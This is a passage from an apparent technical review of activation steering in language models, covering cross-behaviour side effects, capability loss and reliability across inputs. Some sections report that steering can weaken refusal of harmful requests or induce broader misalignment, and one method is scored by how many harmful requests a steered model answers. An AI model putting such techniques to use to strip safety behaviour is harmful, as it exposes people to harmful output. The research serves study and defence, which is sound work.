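For each vector, the researchers first found the range of strengths at which the text did not degenerate. They then generated four answers to each of 96 prompts at five strengths within that range, for a total of about 128,000 answers per model. Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, scored nearly all the behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. For each pair of behaviours, the researchers calculated how quickly the score changed with strength and multiplied that rate by the width of the range. If a score rises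 by 5 per unit of strength and the range is 0.1 wide, the result is +0.5.

Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policies changed initiative by 1.09 points, the largest side effect in that model. In a small control experiment, steering along random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects do not come from disturbing the activations in general.

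Steering that makes a model elaborate more also tends to increase initiative, examples and step-by-step help, and to reduce concise answers. This pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrices. Higher scores for longer answers can explain only part of the pattern, because length accounts for at most 19% of the measured effects. About half of the significant side effects remain largely unchanged after the researchers remove the pattern.

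The effects are often asymmetric. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. In 18–26% of the pairs with significant effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs. Further tests confirmed nearly all of these pairs in the Gemma models and 46 of 53 in Qwen.

Cosine similarity cannot account for this asymmetry, because it is the same between A and B as between B and A. Ong and colleagues tested how well it predicted effects involving behaviours left out of the fit. Ordinary cosine similarity explained about 6% of the variance for Gemma-3-4B, 1% for Gemma-3-12B and 19% for Qwen. They also tried several corrected versions, including one that adjusts for all the vectors pointing in broadly the same direction. No version explained more than 23% for any model, and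 the best version differed between models, so a developer would have to measure the side effects to know which one to use.

A second language model from another family ranked a sample of the answers very similarly to the first, with a correlation of 0.93. But when one of the researchers rated 15 behaviours without seeing the first model's scores, agreement reached the preset threshold for only four. The matrices are therefore better evidence of which scores change than of how large a change a person would notice.

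### Forecasting side effects before steering

Measuring a full matrix is expensive, so Ong and colleagues developed a way to predict side effects from between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers per model. They first train a linear probe for each behaviour, which estimates the behaviour's score from the activations at a later layer. They then fit a matrix W that predicts the later activations from those at the layer where steering takes place. If v is the steering vector for one behaviour and r is the probe for another, the predicted side effect is proportional to

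(Wv)·r

The method estimates what the vector will become after passing through several layers, then reads the second behaviour from that estimate.

A small example shows how this can produce asymmetric effects. Suppose behaviours A and B have the steering vectors (1,0) and (0,1), and each behaviour's probe points in the same direction as its steering vector. The layers between the steering and the probes turn (1,0) into (1,0.5) and (0,1) into (−0.5,1). Steering towards A then raises B by 0.5, while steering towards B lowers A by 0.5. The original vectors are at right angles, so their cosine is zero, which would suggest no side effect.

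To test the method, the researchers left out one steered behaviour at a time and predicted which other behaviours steering it would increase or decrease most. They included only behaviours that the probes could detect reliably. The table gives the average rank correlation between prediction and measurement, where 1 means the two orders match exactly.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
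|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Cosine corrected for the vectors' shared direction | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Forecast from unsteered text | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the effects of the most similar measured behaviour | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Estimated limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecasts are more accurate than cosine similarity but still far below the limit. When all 67 behaviours are included, even those with unreliable probes, the correlations drop to between 0.22 and 0.30. Copying the side effects of a similar behaviour works better, but someone must already have measured them.

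Ong and colleagues emphasise that their method often predicts the direction of a side effect correctly. Among the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, it got the direction right for 68–78%, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. Cosine similarity did almost as well, at 66–75%, and the difference was not statistically significant in any of the three models. Unlike cosine similarity, the new method also covers behaviours that have no working steering vector.

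The forecasts are less useful for finding the largest side effects. That same top 10% contained only about a fifth of the large effects, although the method predicted their direction correctly at least 90% of the time. The size of a change depends mainly on how sensitive the behaviour is to steering in general. A developer could use the forecasts to decide what to test first, but effects lower on the list may still be large.

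### Splitting one vector into several concepts

Some side effects may come from the steering vector, if it contains more than one concept. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, developed a way to split a difference-in-means vector into its parts. They match each activation from the positive texts with the most similar activation from the negative texts and subtract one from the other. They then train a small sparse autoencoder with 16 features on these differences. Each feature provides a candidate vector, and they use language models to describe its effect and discard vectors that are irrelevant, unclear or redundant.

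In one experiment, the positive texts were biomedical and the negative texts covered general topics. The original vector was a mixture, and in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B its parts included cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease.

To measure how consistent each vector was, the researchers steered answers to 128 general instructions and had a language model name the main concept that steering had added to each answer. They then scored how similar these names were, with a higher score meaning that the vector added much the same concept every time. For the biomedical data, the original vectors scored between 0.14 and 0.21, while the averages for their parts were between 0.33 and 0.46. On a second dataset, the parts scored higher on average in three of four cases. In the fourth, the original vector already represented a fairly narrow topic and scored 0.50, while its parts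 averaged 0.44.

Some of this improvement comes from the selection step, which discards inconsistent vectors. Hiramatsu and colleagues claim only that the parts have distinguishable effects on the text, not that they are at right angles. When they removed one unwanted part from a composite vector, behaviour changed clearly at the earlier of the two layers they tested in each model. At the later layer, the change was small in one model and undetectable in the other. Splitting a vector can therefore make steering more precise, but the result still needs testing.

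### How far geometry explains interference

Interference can also affect safety. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that steering towards seemingly unrelated traits can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* that a vector derived from one narrow task can induce much broader misalignment.

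Li and colleagues' results are strong evidence for a geometric explanation of interference. In five of six models, the cosine between a steering vector and the model's refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how steering affected safety. Removing the part of the vector that overlapped with the refusal direction reduced the effect. In the sixth and smallest model, the cosine explained only 2% of the variation.

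Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a vector's similarity to the refusal direction and its effect on refusal. Their result may differ from that of Li and colleagues because the tests differed. Li and colleagues measured responses to harmful requests under adversarial prompts, while Ong and colleagues used a mixture of ordinary and borderline requests. Li and colleagues also tested several candidate refusal directions and chose the one that controlled refusal best. Similarity to a direction may predict interference well when that direction is known to control a behaviour strongly, but poorly for most other directions.

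The experiments on combined vectors are consistent with overlap causing interference, but they don't isolate its effect. For example, language and conciseness overlapped more at later layers, but the change of layer could itself have made them harder to combine. The cross-effect matrices test overlap more directly and across many more behaviours. Matrices built from separate halves of the prompts agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, so measurement noise can't account for most of the variation in cross-effects that cosine similarity leaves unexplained.

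Overlap between steering vectors therefore only partly explains interference between behaviours. Vectors at right angles can still interfere, and steering one behaviour can strengthen a second while steering the second weakens the first, so an adequate explanation has to include how later layers transform each vector. A high cosine similarity is a reason to test a pair of behaviours for interference, but pairs with low similarity still need testing. The matrices were also produced by steering one behaviour at a time, so they don't show whether side effects add up when a developer applies several vectors together.

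## Experiments on lost capability

Some researchers report that steering reduces a model's capability too little to notice, while others describe steered models that never finish an answer. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how strongly they steered and which abilities they tested.

### How researchers measure the loss

The measure that takes the least compute is perplexity on ordinary text, such as Wikipedia articles. The researcher runs the steered model on the text and records the probability it gives to each token that comes next. If every probability is 1/10, the perplexity is 10.

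Perplexity averages over thousands of tokens, so it can hide rare but serious errors. Suppose steering leaves the probabilities of 99 in every 100 tokens unchanged but cuts the probability of the other from 1/10 to 1/1,000. Perplexity rises by only 4.7%, even if the affected token is a digit in a calculation. Some researchers instead have the unsteered model score text that the steered model wrote. A model stuck on one phrase can score well on this measure, because repetition is easy to predict.

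Multiple-choice tests measure knowledge more directly. MMLU has questions on academic and professional subjects, ARC-Challenge covers school science, and in HellaSwag the model picks the ending that best continues a short description. Researchers usually compare the scores the model gives to the possible answers instead of having it write one. Steering can lower the score of the right answer without changing its rank, so accuracy stays the same. A model can also pick the right letter even when it can no longer write a coherent explanation.

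Mathematics tests such as GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, require the model to write out its working, so small errors accumulate. If steering adds a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake at each token, it spoils 0.1% of one-token answers but about 18% of 200-token answers.

IFEval tests instruction following with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit, so an answer can meet them all and still be wrong.

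Open-ended answers need a judge, usually another language model. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same judge and grading instructions as AxBench. In a check for AxBench, five people each rated 30 steered answers. The judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.58, about the same as the 0.57 between raters. The judge is therefore about as reliable as a single human rater, which is not very reliable for any one answer. Yang and colleagues also limited open-ended answers to 128 tokens, so the scores do not reflect any deterioration after that point.

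### Setting a limit on the loss in advance

A developer who tries many layers and strengths will find some that look harmless by luck. To guard against this, *How Far Can You Steer?* chose each setting on one set of questions and tested it on another. The experiment used contrastive activation addition on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It steered seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, both up and down.

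For each behaviour, the researcher chose the layer where steering had the most effect, then looked for the steering strength there that changed the behaviour most without lowering the model's score on MMLU, ARC-Challenge or HellaSwag by more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. If no strength qualified, the researcher left the model unsteered. The largest change at each permitted loss forms what the paper calls a behaviour-capability frontier. The researcher then fixed these settings and tested them on new questions.

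Four models, seven behaviours and two directions give 56 cases for each limit. In the table, a setting passes if it still changes the behaviour and stays within the limit on the new questions.

| Permitted loss | Cases with a usable strength | Passed on new questions | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

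Most failures at the 1-point limit came from lost capability. Of the 24 settings, 23 still changed the behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the limit. Across all the different settings, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by almost as much on the new questions (an average of 12.4 percentage points) as on the first ones (12.5).

The 1-point results partly reflect the strictness of the test. The researcher calculated a confidence interval for the change in accuracy on each benchmark and required its lower end to stay within the limit. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 5% of 1,500 questions, with as many gains as losses. The 95% confidence interval then extends about 1.1 points either side of zero. This steering leaves overall accuracy unchanged, but it fails the 1-point limit and easily passes the 3-point limit. Some of the improvement between the first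 two rows of the table may therefore reflect a smaller effect of statistical noise.

The settings chosen at the 3-point limit did more damage on tests that were not used to choose them. On average, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.2 points. The GSM8K figure is uncertain because the test used only 64 problems, each worth about 1.6 points. Only 14 of the 56 cases showed a clear loss on their own. All 56 used the same problems, so averaging them does not remove any quirks of that small set. Even so, if errors accumulate, one would expect a larger loss on written reasoning than on multiple-choice questions.

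Another kind of damage appeared in free writing. The researcher compared answers to the same prompt with steering in each direction and without steering. In 12 of these 288 comparisons, all from Llama 3.1, at least one answer had not ended after 4,096 tokens.

The hallucination vector also stopped working as intended in free writing. On a scale from 0 to 4, hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether the researcher steered towards it or away from it. General damage to the model could explain both increases. However, a language model assigned the scores, and the researcher did not check them against human ratings.

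### Comparing damage with the strength of the concept

A frontier based on three benchmarks can miss losses that those benchmarks don't measure, so Yang and colleagues measured eleven kinds of damage. Their test suite, SteerScope, covers 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it. They used up to 500 concepts and had a judge score each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept.

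Two of the eleven damage measures are the fluency of the answer and its relevance to the user's request. The other nine cover knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. Yang and colleagues expressed each change as a fraction of the measure's full range and averaged the results. An average of 0.10 means that the measures worsened by 10% of their range on average.

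The researchers then varied the steering strength and plotted damage against concept expression. Stronger expression generally came with more damage. No activation steering method expressed the concepts more clearly than prompting without also doing more damage. One method, A-PSR, learns steering vectors for all layers and adjusts their strength at each token. It raised expression by 1.20 points in the smaller model, with average damage of 0.11, and by 1.30 points in the larger model, with average damage of 0.12.

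An average of 0.12 could mean that every measure worsened by 12%, or that two worsened by 66% and the other nine stayed the same. Improvements on some measures can also cancel losses on others. A model that produces gibberish would probably comply with fewer harmful requests, which would count as an improvement in the average.

To test whether the result depended on weighting the measures equally, Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights. When all sets of weights were equally likely, in at least 99.8% of trials for each model no other method beat prompting on both expression and damage. When they concentrated the weights on a few measures, that share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. A developer who cares about only one or two abilities could therefore have reason to choose another method.

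The separate scores show more clearly what an answer loses. The next table gives results for English requests on the smaller model, using 50 concepts. All three columns use the 0–2 scale.

| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
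| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| ReFT-r1, a single learned direction | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Difference in means lost nearly as much relevance and fluency as it gained in concept expression. Methods that learn from the output generally did better, probably because their training can penalise bad text. A-PSR and LoReFT expressed the concept more strongly than prompting, so they may suit a developer who needs that extra strength and can accept less relevant answers.

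Three choices in the experiment could have affected this comparison. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength using the same English requests on which they tested it, which favours methods with an adjustable strength over prompting. But they steered all single-layer methods at layer 20, which is about 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% through the larger one. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, the best layers for three of the four models were 35–52% of the way through, so difference in means might have done better at an earlier layer in the smaller model. The concepts also came from the same kind of list as those in AxBench, which favours topics that are easy to request in a prompt.

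Steering doesn't always reduce capability. On the smaller model, some vectors slightly improved MMLU accuracy at low strengths, and reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss. The sign of the vector would not matter in this way if weak steering only added noise. Wolf and colleagues' theorem does not account for this kind of effect because it treats the changes on unrelated questions as random.

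### Why honesty steering did more damage than compassion steering

The same steering method can preserve capability for one concept and reduce it for another. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) found this in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They used steering to try to restore honesty or compassion in Llama-3.3-70B when the system prompt instructed the opposite. The honesty prompt described a mistake the model had made and told the model to conceal it. The compassion prompt told the model to be dismissive towards distressed users.

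They trained a linear probe on activations from good and bad responses. It provided a steering direction and a boundary between the two groups, which they used in three ways:

- Uniform steering adds the same vector to every token.
- Target steering changes only tokens on the bad side of the boundary and moves them all to one fixed position on the good side.
- Mirror steering also changes only tokens on the bad side, but moves each one in proportion to its distance from the boundary.

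Uniform steering for both honesty and compassion reduced performance on MMLU and two tests of open-ended answers, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. Mirror steering preserved performance best. Target steering preserved it for compassion but reduced it for honesty.

Herbster and colleagues traced the loss to the position of the honesty boundary. In Llama, activations from ordinary text, such as MMLU questions, lay near the boundary or on its dishonest side, so target steering changed many tokens unrelated to honesty. In Qwen3.6-27B, honesty steering with the same method preserved capability.

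The training data may partly explain this. The probe was trained only on responses that disclosed or concealed a mistake. A question about chemistry does neither, but the probe still places it on one side of the decision boundary. Adding ordinary text to the training data might help, and a developer could check how many ordinary tokens fall on the wrong side before using the vector.

How far steering moves each token also matters. If the boundary is at 0 and honest responses have an average position of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, then the target used in the honesty experiment, 36 standard deviations beyond the average, is at 4.6. Target steering moves an ordinary token at −0.1 by 4.7, while mirror steering, at the strength the researchers chose for it, moves it by only 0.8. A clearly dishonest token at −1 moves by 5.6 under target steering and by 8 under mirror steering. Mirror steering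 can therefore make large changes to clearly dishonest text while leaving borderline text almost unchanged.

Herbster and colleagues also compared steering every token, including those in the prompt, with steering only the response tokens. Each cell in the table shows the score for honesty or compassion, followed by coherence, both out of 100. Honesty was 24 and compassion 25 with the bad prompt and no steering, and they were 93 and 81 with a good prompt.

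| Concept and method | Every token steered | Response tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, uniform | 75 / 89 | 38 / 91 |
| Honesty, target | 77 / 87 | 42 / 89 |
| Honesty, mirror | 62 / 89 | 42 / 91 |
| Compassion, uniform | 78 / 87 | 62 / 93 |
| Compassion, target | 75 / 91 | 62 / 94 |
| Compassion, mirror | 71 / 95 | 62 / 94 |

For honesty, leaving the prompt unsteered raised coherence by two points but lowered honesty by 20 to 37 points. For compassion, the tradeoff was better with uniform steering, which raised coherence by six points and lowered compassion by 16. Choosing which tokens to steer by their activations seems more promising than choosing them by their position in the conversation, at least for honesty.

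Coherence scores were a poor guide to lost capability. Uniform and mirror steering toward honesty both scored 89 for coherence, even though uniform steering did worse on the capability benchmarks. In conversations with several turns, uniform steering repeated the most text from earlier turns and mirror steering repeated the least.

### Why some reported losses are small and others large

In 2024, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic steered 29 features related to social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet and found that the loss of capability depended on steering strength. Between about −5 and 5 on their scale, steering changed the model's answers with little loss on knowledge tests. Stronger steering in either direction reduced capability, and at the extremes it could make the model unusable.

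This range does not apply to other methods. The length of the added vector relative to a typical activation is a better guide. *How Far Can You Steer?* reports a rank correlation of 0.82 between this relative length and the loss on Wikipedia text. The correlation with lost accuracy on GSM8K was weaker, at 0.57, perhaps because the test had few problems.

The effect of steering strength also depends on the layer. In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, uniform compassion steering worked best at layer 29. At high strengths, coherence fell sharply when the researchers steered beyond layer 30. A developer who keeps the same strength but steers at a slightly later layer could therefore get much less coherent text.

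The same steered model can look almost unharmed or badly damaged, depending on the test. Van der Weij and colleagues measured next-token accuracy at a moderate steering strength and found a drop of a couple of percentage points. The losses of 15–20% that Bartoszcze and colleagues cite came from MT-Bench, where a judge grades whole answers in a conversation. One bad sentence can spoil a whole answer but has little effect on next-token accuracy, which counts every token equally.

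A benchmark can also be too hard to reveal damage, because a model can't lose accuracy on questions it already gets wrong. Yang and colleagues suggest this is one reason their damage measures agreed less with one another on the smaller Gemma model than on the larger one. If they are right, a small loss in a weak model is poor evidence of what would happen in a stronger one.

The honesty and compassion experiments show that the concept and the choice of tokens also matter. A finding that steering is harmless therefore applies only to the vector, layer and strength used, and to the abilities the researchers tested. Findings of large losses are equally specific, since some come from strengths that a careful developer would reject.

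### Training a model to tolerate steering

One remedy is to fine-tune the model before steering it. Stickland and colleagues train it so that, on harmless requests, its output with steering stays close to the original model's output without steering. The training leaves out harmful requests, so steering can still change how the model responds to them.

On Llama 2 7B Chat, the method's best version prevented 44% of the jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that had worked on the original model. Its MT-Bench score on harmless requests stayed close to the original model's. The method loses one advantage of activation steering because the developer has to change the model's weights. It also protects performance only on the kinds of requests included in the training.

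Anthropic researchers considered steering during training for a different reason in their 2025 work on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. Fine-tuning on flawed data can strengthen these traits. The researchers found that subtracting the corresponding vector whenever the model runs suppressed the traits but could also lower MMLU accuracy.

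An alternative to steering after training is to add the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, fine-tuning changes the weights less to produce it. In experiments, this limited the unwanted change and preserved MMLU accuracy better than steering after training. The developer has to know in advance which trait to prevent, and the method can't repair a model that has already acquired one.

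### Choosing a less damaging change

Another approach keeps the weights fixed and changes the activations differently. Many different activations can be equally well aligned with a target concept, and in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) choose the one that should disturb other features least.

Let h be the original activation and x the steered one, both scaled to length 1. For another feature with direction f, steering changes the reading by f·(x − h). Nguyen and colleagues define collateral damage as the average square of this change over all the other features:

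damage = (x − h)ᵀ M (x − h)

Here M is the average of ffᵀ. Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so the researchers estimate M by averaging hhᵀ over activations from ordinary text. By this estimate, a change does more damage along directions where ordinary activations tend to be large. Their method, COAST, searches for the x that does the least damage among those with the required cosine similarity to the target.

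Suppose the target direction is (1,0,0), the original activation is (0,0.6,0.8), and the developer wants a cosine of 0.6 with the target. Turning the activation straight towards the target gives (0.6,0.48,0.64). If a change to the second number does 25 times as much damage as the same change to either of the others, the total damage is 0.75. The activation (0.6,0.6,0.53) also has a length of 1 and a cosine of 0.6 with the target, but it leaves the second number unchanged, which reduces the damage to 0.43.

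Nguyen and colleagues measured steering success by the share of harmful requests that the steered model answered. On Gemma-2-9B-it, ordinary vector addition lowered benchmark performance by 10–20% when it succeeded on 30–40% of requests. Angular steering, which rotates activations within a fixed plane, preserved benchmark performance but succeeded on less than 10% of requests.

COAST reportedly improved accuracy by up to 20% over vector addition at the same success rate, and improved the success rate by up to 30% over angular steering. These are the largest gains, so typical ones may be smaller. COAST added 0.9% to 4% overhead to running the model.

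On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the damage measure also had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with accuracy on each of six benchmarks. This is encouraging, but many measures that increase with steering strength could have a similar correlation. A harder test would compare changes of the same size in different directions and check whether those with lower predicted damage preserve more accuracy.

The estimate of M can also miss features that are rarely active but essential, such as one the model needs only for an unusual kind of calculation. It treats a direction as important if ordinary activations are often large along it, so COAST would treat changes to such a feature as doing little harm. Null-space methods, which try to leave a chosen set of ordinary activations unchanged, also depend on which texts the developer collects. The developer can reduce the risk in both approaches by including text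 from the tasks the model will perform.

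## Experiments on reliability across inputs and settings

A steering vector can strengthen a behaviour on average while weakening it on many inputs. Suppose steering raises a behaviour score by 0.2 on average, and its effects on different inputs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3. Zero is two-thirds of a standard deviation below the average, so steering lowers the score on about 25% of inputs. In a test on 500 inputs, the average effect would still be about 15 standard errors above zero, so steering would look like a clear success.

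The average and standard deviation together don't determine how many inputs fail. If half the inputs rise by 0.5 and the other half fall by 0.1, the average is again 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.3, but 50% of inputs move the wrong way. If every effect grows in proportion to steering strength, stronger steering would not help in either case, because it would increase both the gains and the losses and the same inputs would fail.

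### Anti-steerable inputs

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of steering on each input separately. The experiments applied contrastive activation addition to Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, using 40 datasets of two-option questions. Most of the datasets came from a collection written by a language model, with 1,000 questions per behaviour.

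For each question, they took the model's raw score for the answer that matched the behaviour and subtracted its raw score for the other answer. They repeated this at seven steering strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the differences. The slope, which they call steerability, is positive if stronger steering favours the matching answer. They call inputs with a negative slope anti-steerable.

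On several datasets, almost half the inputs were anti-steerable. The slopes usually clustered around one value where steering worked well, but more often formed two clusters, sometimes with one below zero, where it worked poorly. The dataset on preferring immediate rewards had two clusters.

The format of the answers explains part of this. Tan and colleagues balanced the training data so that the matching answer was equally often A or B, and equally often "Yes" or "No". The models were still easier to steer towards some of these options than others. For example, if steering raises the matching answer by 0.3 and separately raises "Yes" over "No" by 1, the effect is +1.3 when the matching answer is "Yes" and −0.7 when it is "No". The average effect is still positive, at 0.3, even though half the inputs are anti-steerable.

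The favoured option differed between datasets, so no single correction would remove the bias. The answer format explained much of the variation between inputs on some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained on others.

Both models are old, so the exact percentages may not apply to current ones. But the datasets that were easy to steer in Llama also tended to be easy to steer in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77. How well steering works therefore seems to depend more on the behaviour and the questions used to represent it than on the model.

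### Carrying a vector over to new prompts

A developer usually computes a vector with one set of prompts and uses it with others. Tan and colleagues tested how well this works by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. In some tests, they computed the vector from ordinary prompts and applied it when the user's message contained such an instruction. In others, they computed it with a system prompt that encouraged the behaviour and applied it when the user discouraged the behaviour, or the reverse.

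Vectors that worked well in the original setting tended to work well in the new one, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. On average, though, the vectors worked less well in the new settings, particularly in Qwen. A high rank correlation is compatible with this drop, since the correlation would be 1 even if every vector lost half its effect.

Steering transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. This is inconvenient for developers, who often want to steer a model because its prompt leads it to behave differently. The relationship was weak, though. The rank correlation between the difference in behaviour and the share of the effect that carried over was −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen.

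### Steering inputs that already show the behaviour

Steering sometimes fails because the model didn't need it. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, looked separately at questions on which a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model already preferred the answer matching the target behaviour. The table shows how many percentage points that answer's probability changed when they steered towards the behaviour.

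| Behaviour | Difference in means | Probe weights |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AI systems | −9.1 | +8.8 |
| Accepting changes to its goals | −44.4 | +10.7 |
| Choosing one box in Newcomb's problem, a decision puzzle | −6.6 | +12.4 |
| Refusal | −33.5 | +2.6 |
| Self-awareness | −20.8 | +1.4 |
| Survival instinct | −53.3 | +7.4 |
| Wealth seeking | −24.0 | +9.8 |

Difference in means reduced the behaviour in all seven cases, although it beat the probe in all seven when Im and Li averaged over every question. It evidently gained more on the questions the model had been getting wrong.

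Im and Li prove that the difference in means is the single vector that, when added to negative activations, minimizes their average squared distance from their positive partners. This measure does not penalize overshooting when a developer adds the vector to an activation that is already positive. The probe vectors were also much shorter, which may explain why they did less harm.

The table may overstate the losses, because they do not fit the paper's other results. On questions about accepting changes to its goals, steering along the main principal component left accuracy at 62% in both directions, so the unsteered model probably preferred the matching answer on about 62% of the questions. If steering lowered the probability of that answer by 44 points on those questions, it could be at most 56% afterwards. The average over all questions could then be at most about 72%, even if every other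 question reached 100%, but Im and Li report 86%. They may have used different steering strengths for the two results. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because it was the same for all seven behaviours and overshooting would explain it.

A developer can reduce this kind of harm by checking the unsteered model first and steering only when the behaviour is missing. This check requires extra computation and does not help with anti-steerable inputs on which the behaviour is missing.

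### Why training pairs that disagree make poor vectors

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause of unreliability in the contrastive pairs. Braun expanded the work in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, published in February 2026. Both studies used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets from the collection that Tan and colleagues had used. Braun computed each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 new questions. At a steering strength of 1, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all test inputs, and the share in individual datasets ranged from 3% to 50%.

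Each contrastive pair gives its own estimate of the steering direction, the difference dᵢ between its positive and negative activations. The steering vector v is the average of these differences. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between each difference and the steering vector:

agreement = (1/N) Σ (dᵢ·v)/(|dᵢ||v|)

If two pairs have the differences (3,1) and (3,−1), the steering vector is (3,0) and the agreement is 0.95. If they have the differences (1,3) and (1,−3), the vector is (1,0) and the agreement is only 0.32. All four differences have the same length, but in the second case the larger component of each cancels out in the average.

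Braun found that datasets with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs, and both relationships were statistically significant. The individual differences were typically about twice as long as the steering vector on the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long on the least steerable ones. If all the differences in a dataset have the same length, these ratios correspond to agreements of about 0.5, which is still far from full agreement, and less than 0.25.

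Part of the link with effect size comes from how Braun measured it. A vector from pairs that disagree is shorter, so it gives the model a smaller push at a multiplier of 1. The share of anti-steerable inputs is a better test, because even a small push in the right direction moves an input the right way.

A shortage of training pairs can't explain the failures. For most datasets, a steering vector made from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one made from 500. More data of the same kind would therefore hardly change the vector.

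Braun also measured how well positive and negative activations separate along the steering vector, using d′, the distance between the two groups' averages divided by the typical standard deviation within a group. If the averages are at 1 and −1 and each group has a standard deviation of 0.25, d′ is 8 and the groups hardly overlap. With a standard deviation of 1, d′ is 2, and about 16% of each group lies on the wrong side of the midpoint. Datasets with a higher d′ were easier to steer and had fewer anti-steerable inputs.

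Trained linear classifiers separated the two groups much better, even on datasets that were hard to steer. However, Braun tested the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations used to train them, and in a space with 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, whatever their labels. The result is therefore weak evidence that a better steering direction exists.

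### Changing the prompts changes the vector but not its reliability

If disagreement between pairs causes unreliable steering, better training prompts might fix it. Braun and colleagues compared seven prompt formats that used different combinations of a prefilled answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. For the same behaviour, vectors from different formats had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, so some pointed in almost unrelated directions. No format was clearly best, and between 29% and 43% of inputs were anti-steerable, depending on the format.

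*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that instructions and worked examples greatly increased directional agreement among the pairs but did not make steering more reliable. Perhaps the pairs agreed because they all contained the same instruction, and the vector captured its presence. High agreement can therefore mean that the pairs share something irrelevant. Agreement seems useful for comparing behaviours when the prompt format stays the same, but not for choosing a format.

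All test questions used the format with answer options and no added instruction, which may have favoured vectors computed from similar prompts. The comparison between formats is therefore less certain than the differences between datasets, which appeared with every format.

### Signatures of steerability in newer models

Bhattarai and Alhanai (*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, September 2026) tested directional agreement and three other measures on six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They used 38 multiple-choice datasets, of which 26 covered personality and attitudes, 5 truthfulness and 7 safety. They computed the measures on one half of each dataset and steerability on the other.

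Their best predictor was the signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the positive and negative groups. A vector of length 3 and a total variance of 9 give a ratio of 1. Manifold capacity measures how few random dimensions are enough to keep the two groups separable. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the differences between pairs occupy.

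| Measure | Correlation with steerability in each of the six models | Comparing datasets at the same layer | Comparing layers for the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The correlations in the last two columns combine all six models. For a developer deciding whether a concept is worth steering, the relevant comparison is between datasets, where directional agreement has a correlation of 0.68 with steerability. Agreement therefore accounts for about 46% of the variation, which makes it a useful screening test but leaves more than half unexplained. The rank correlations for choosing a layer were lower, at 0.56 for both agreement and the signal-to-noise ratio.

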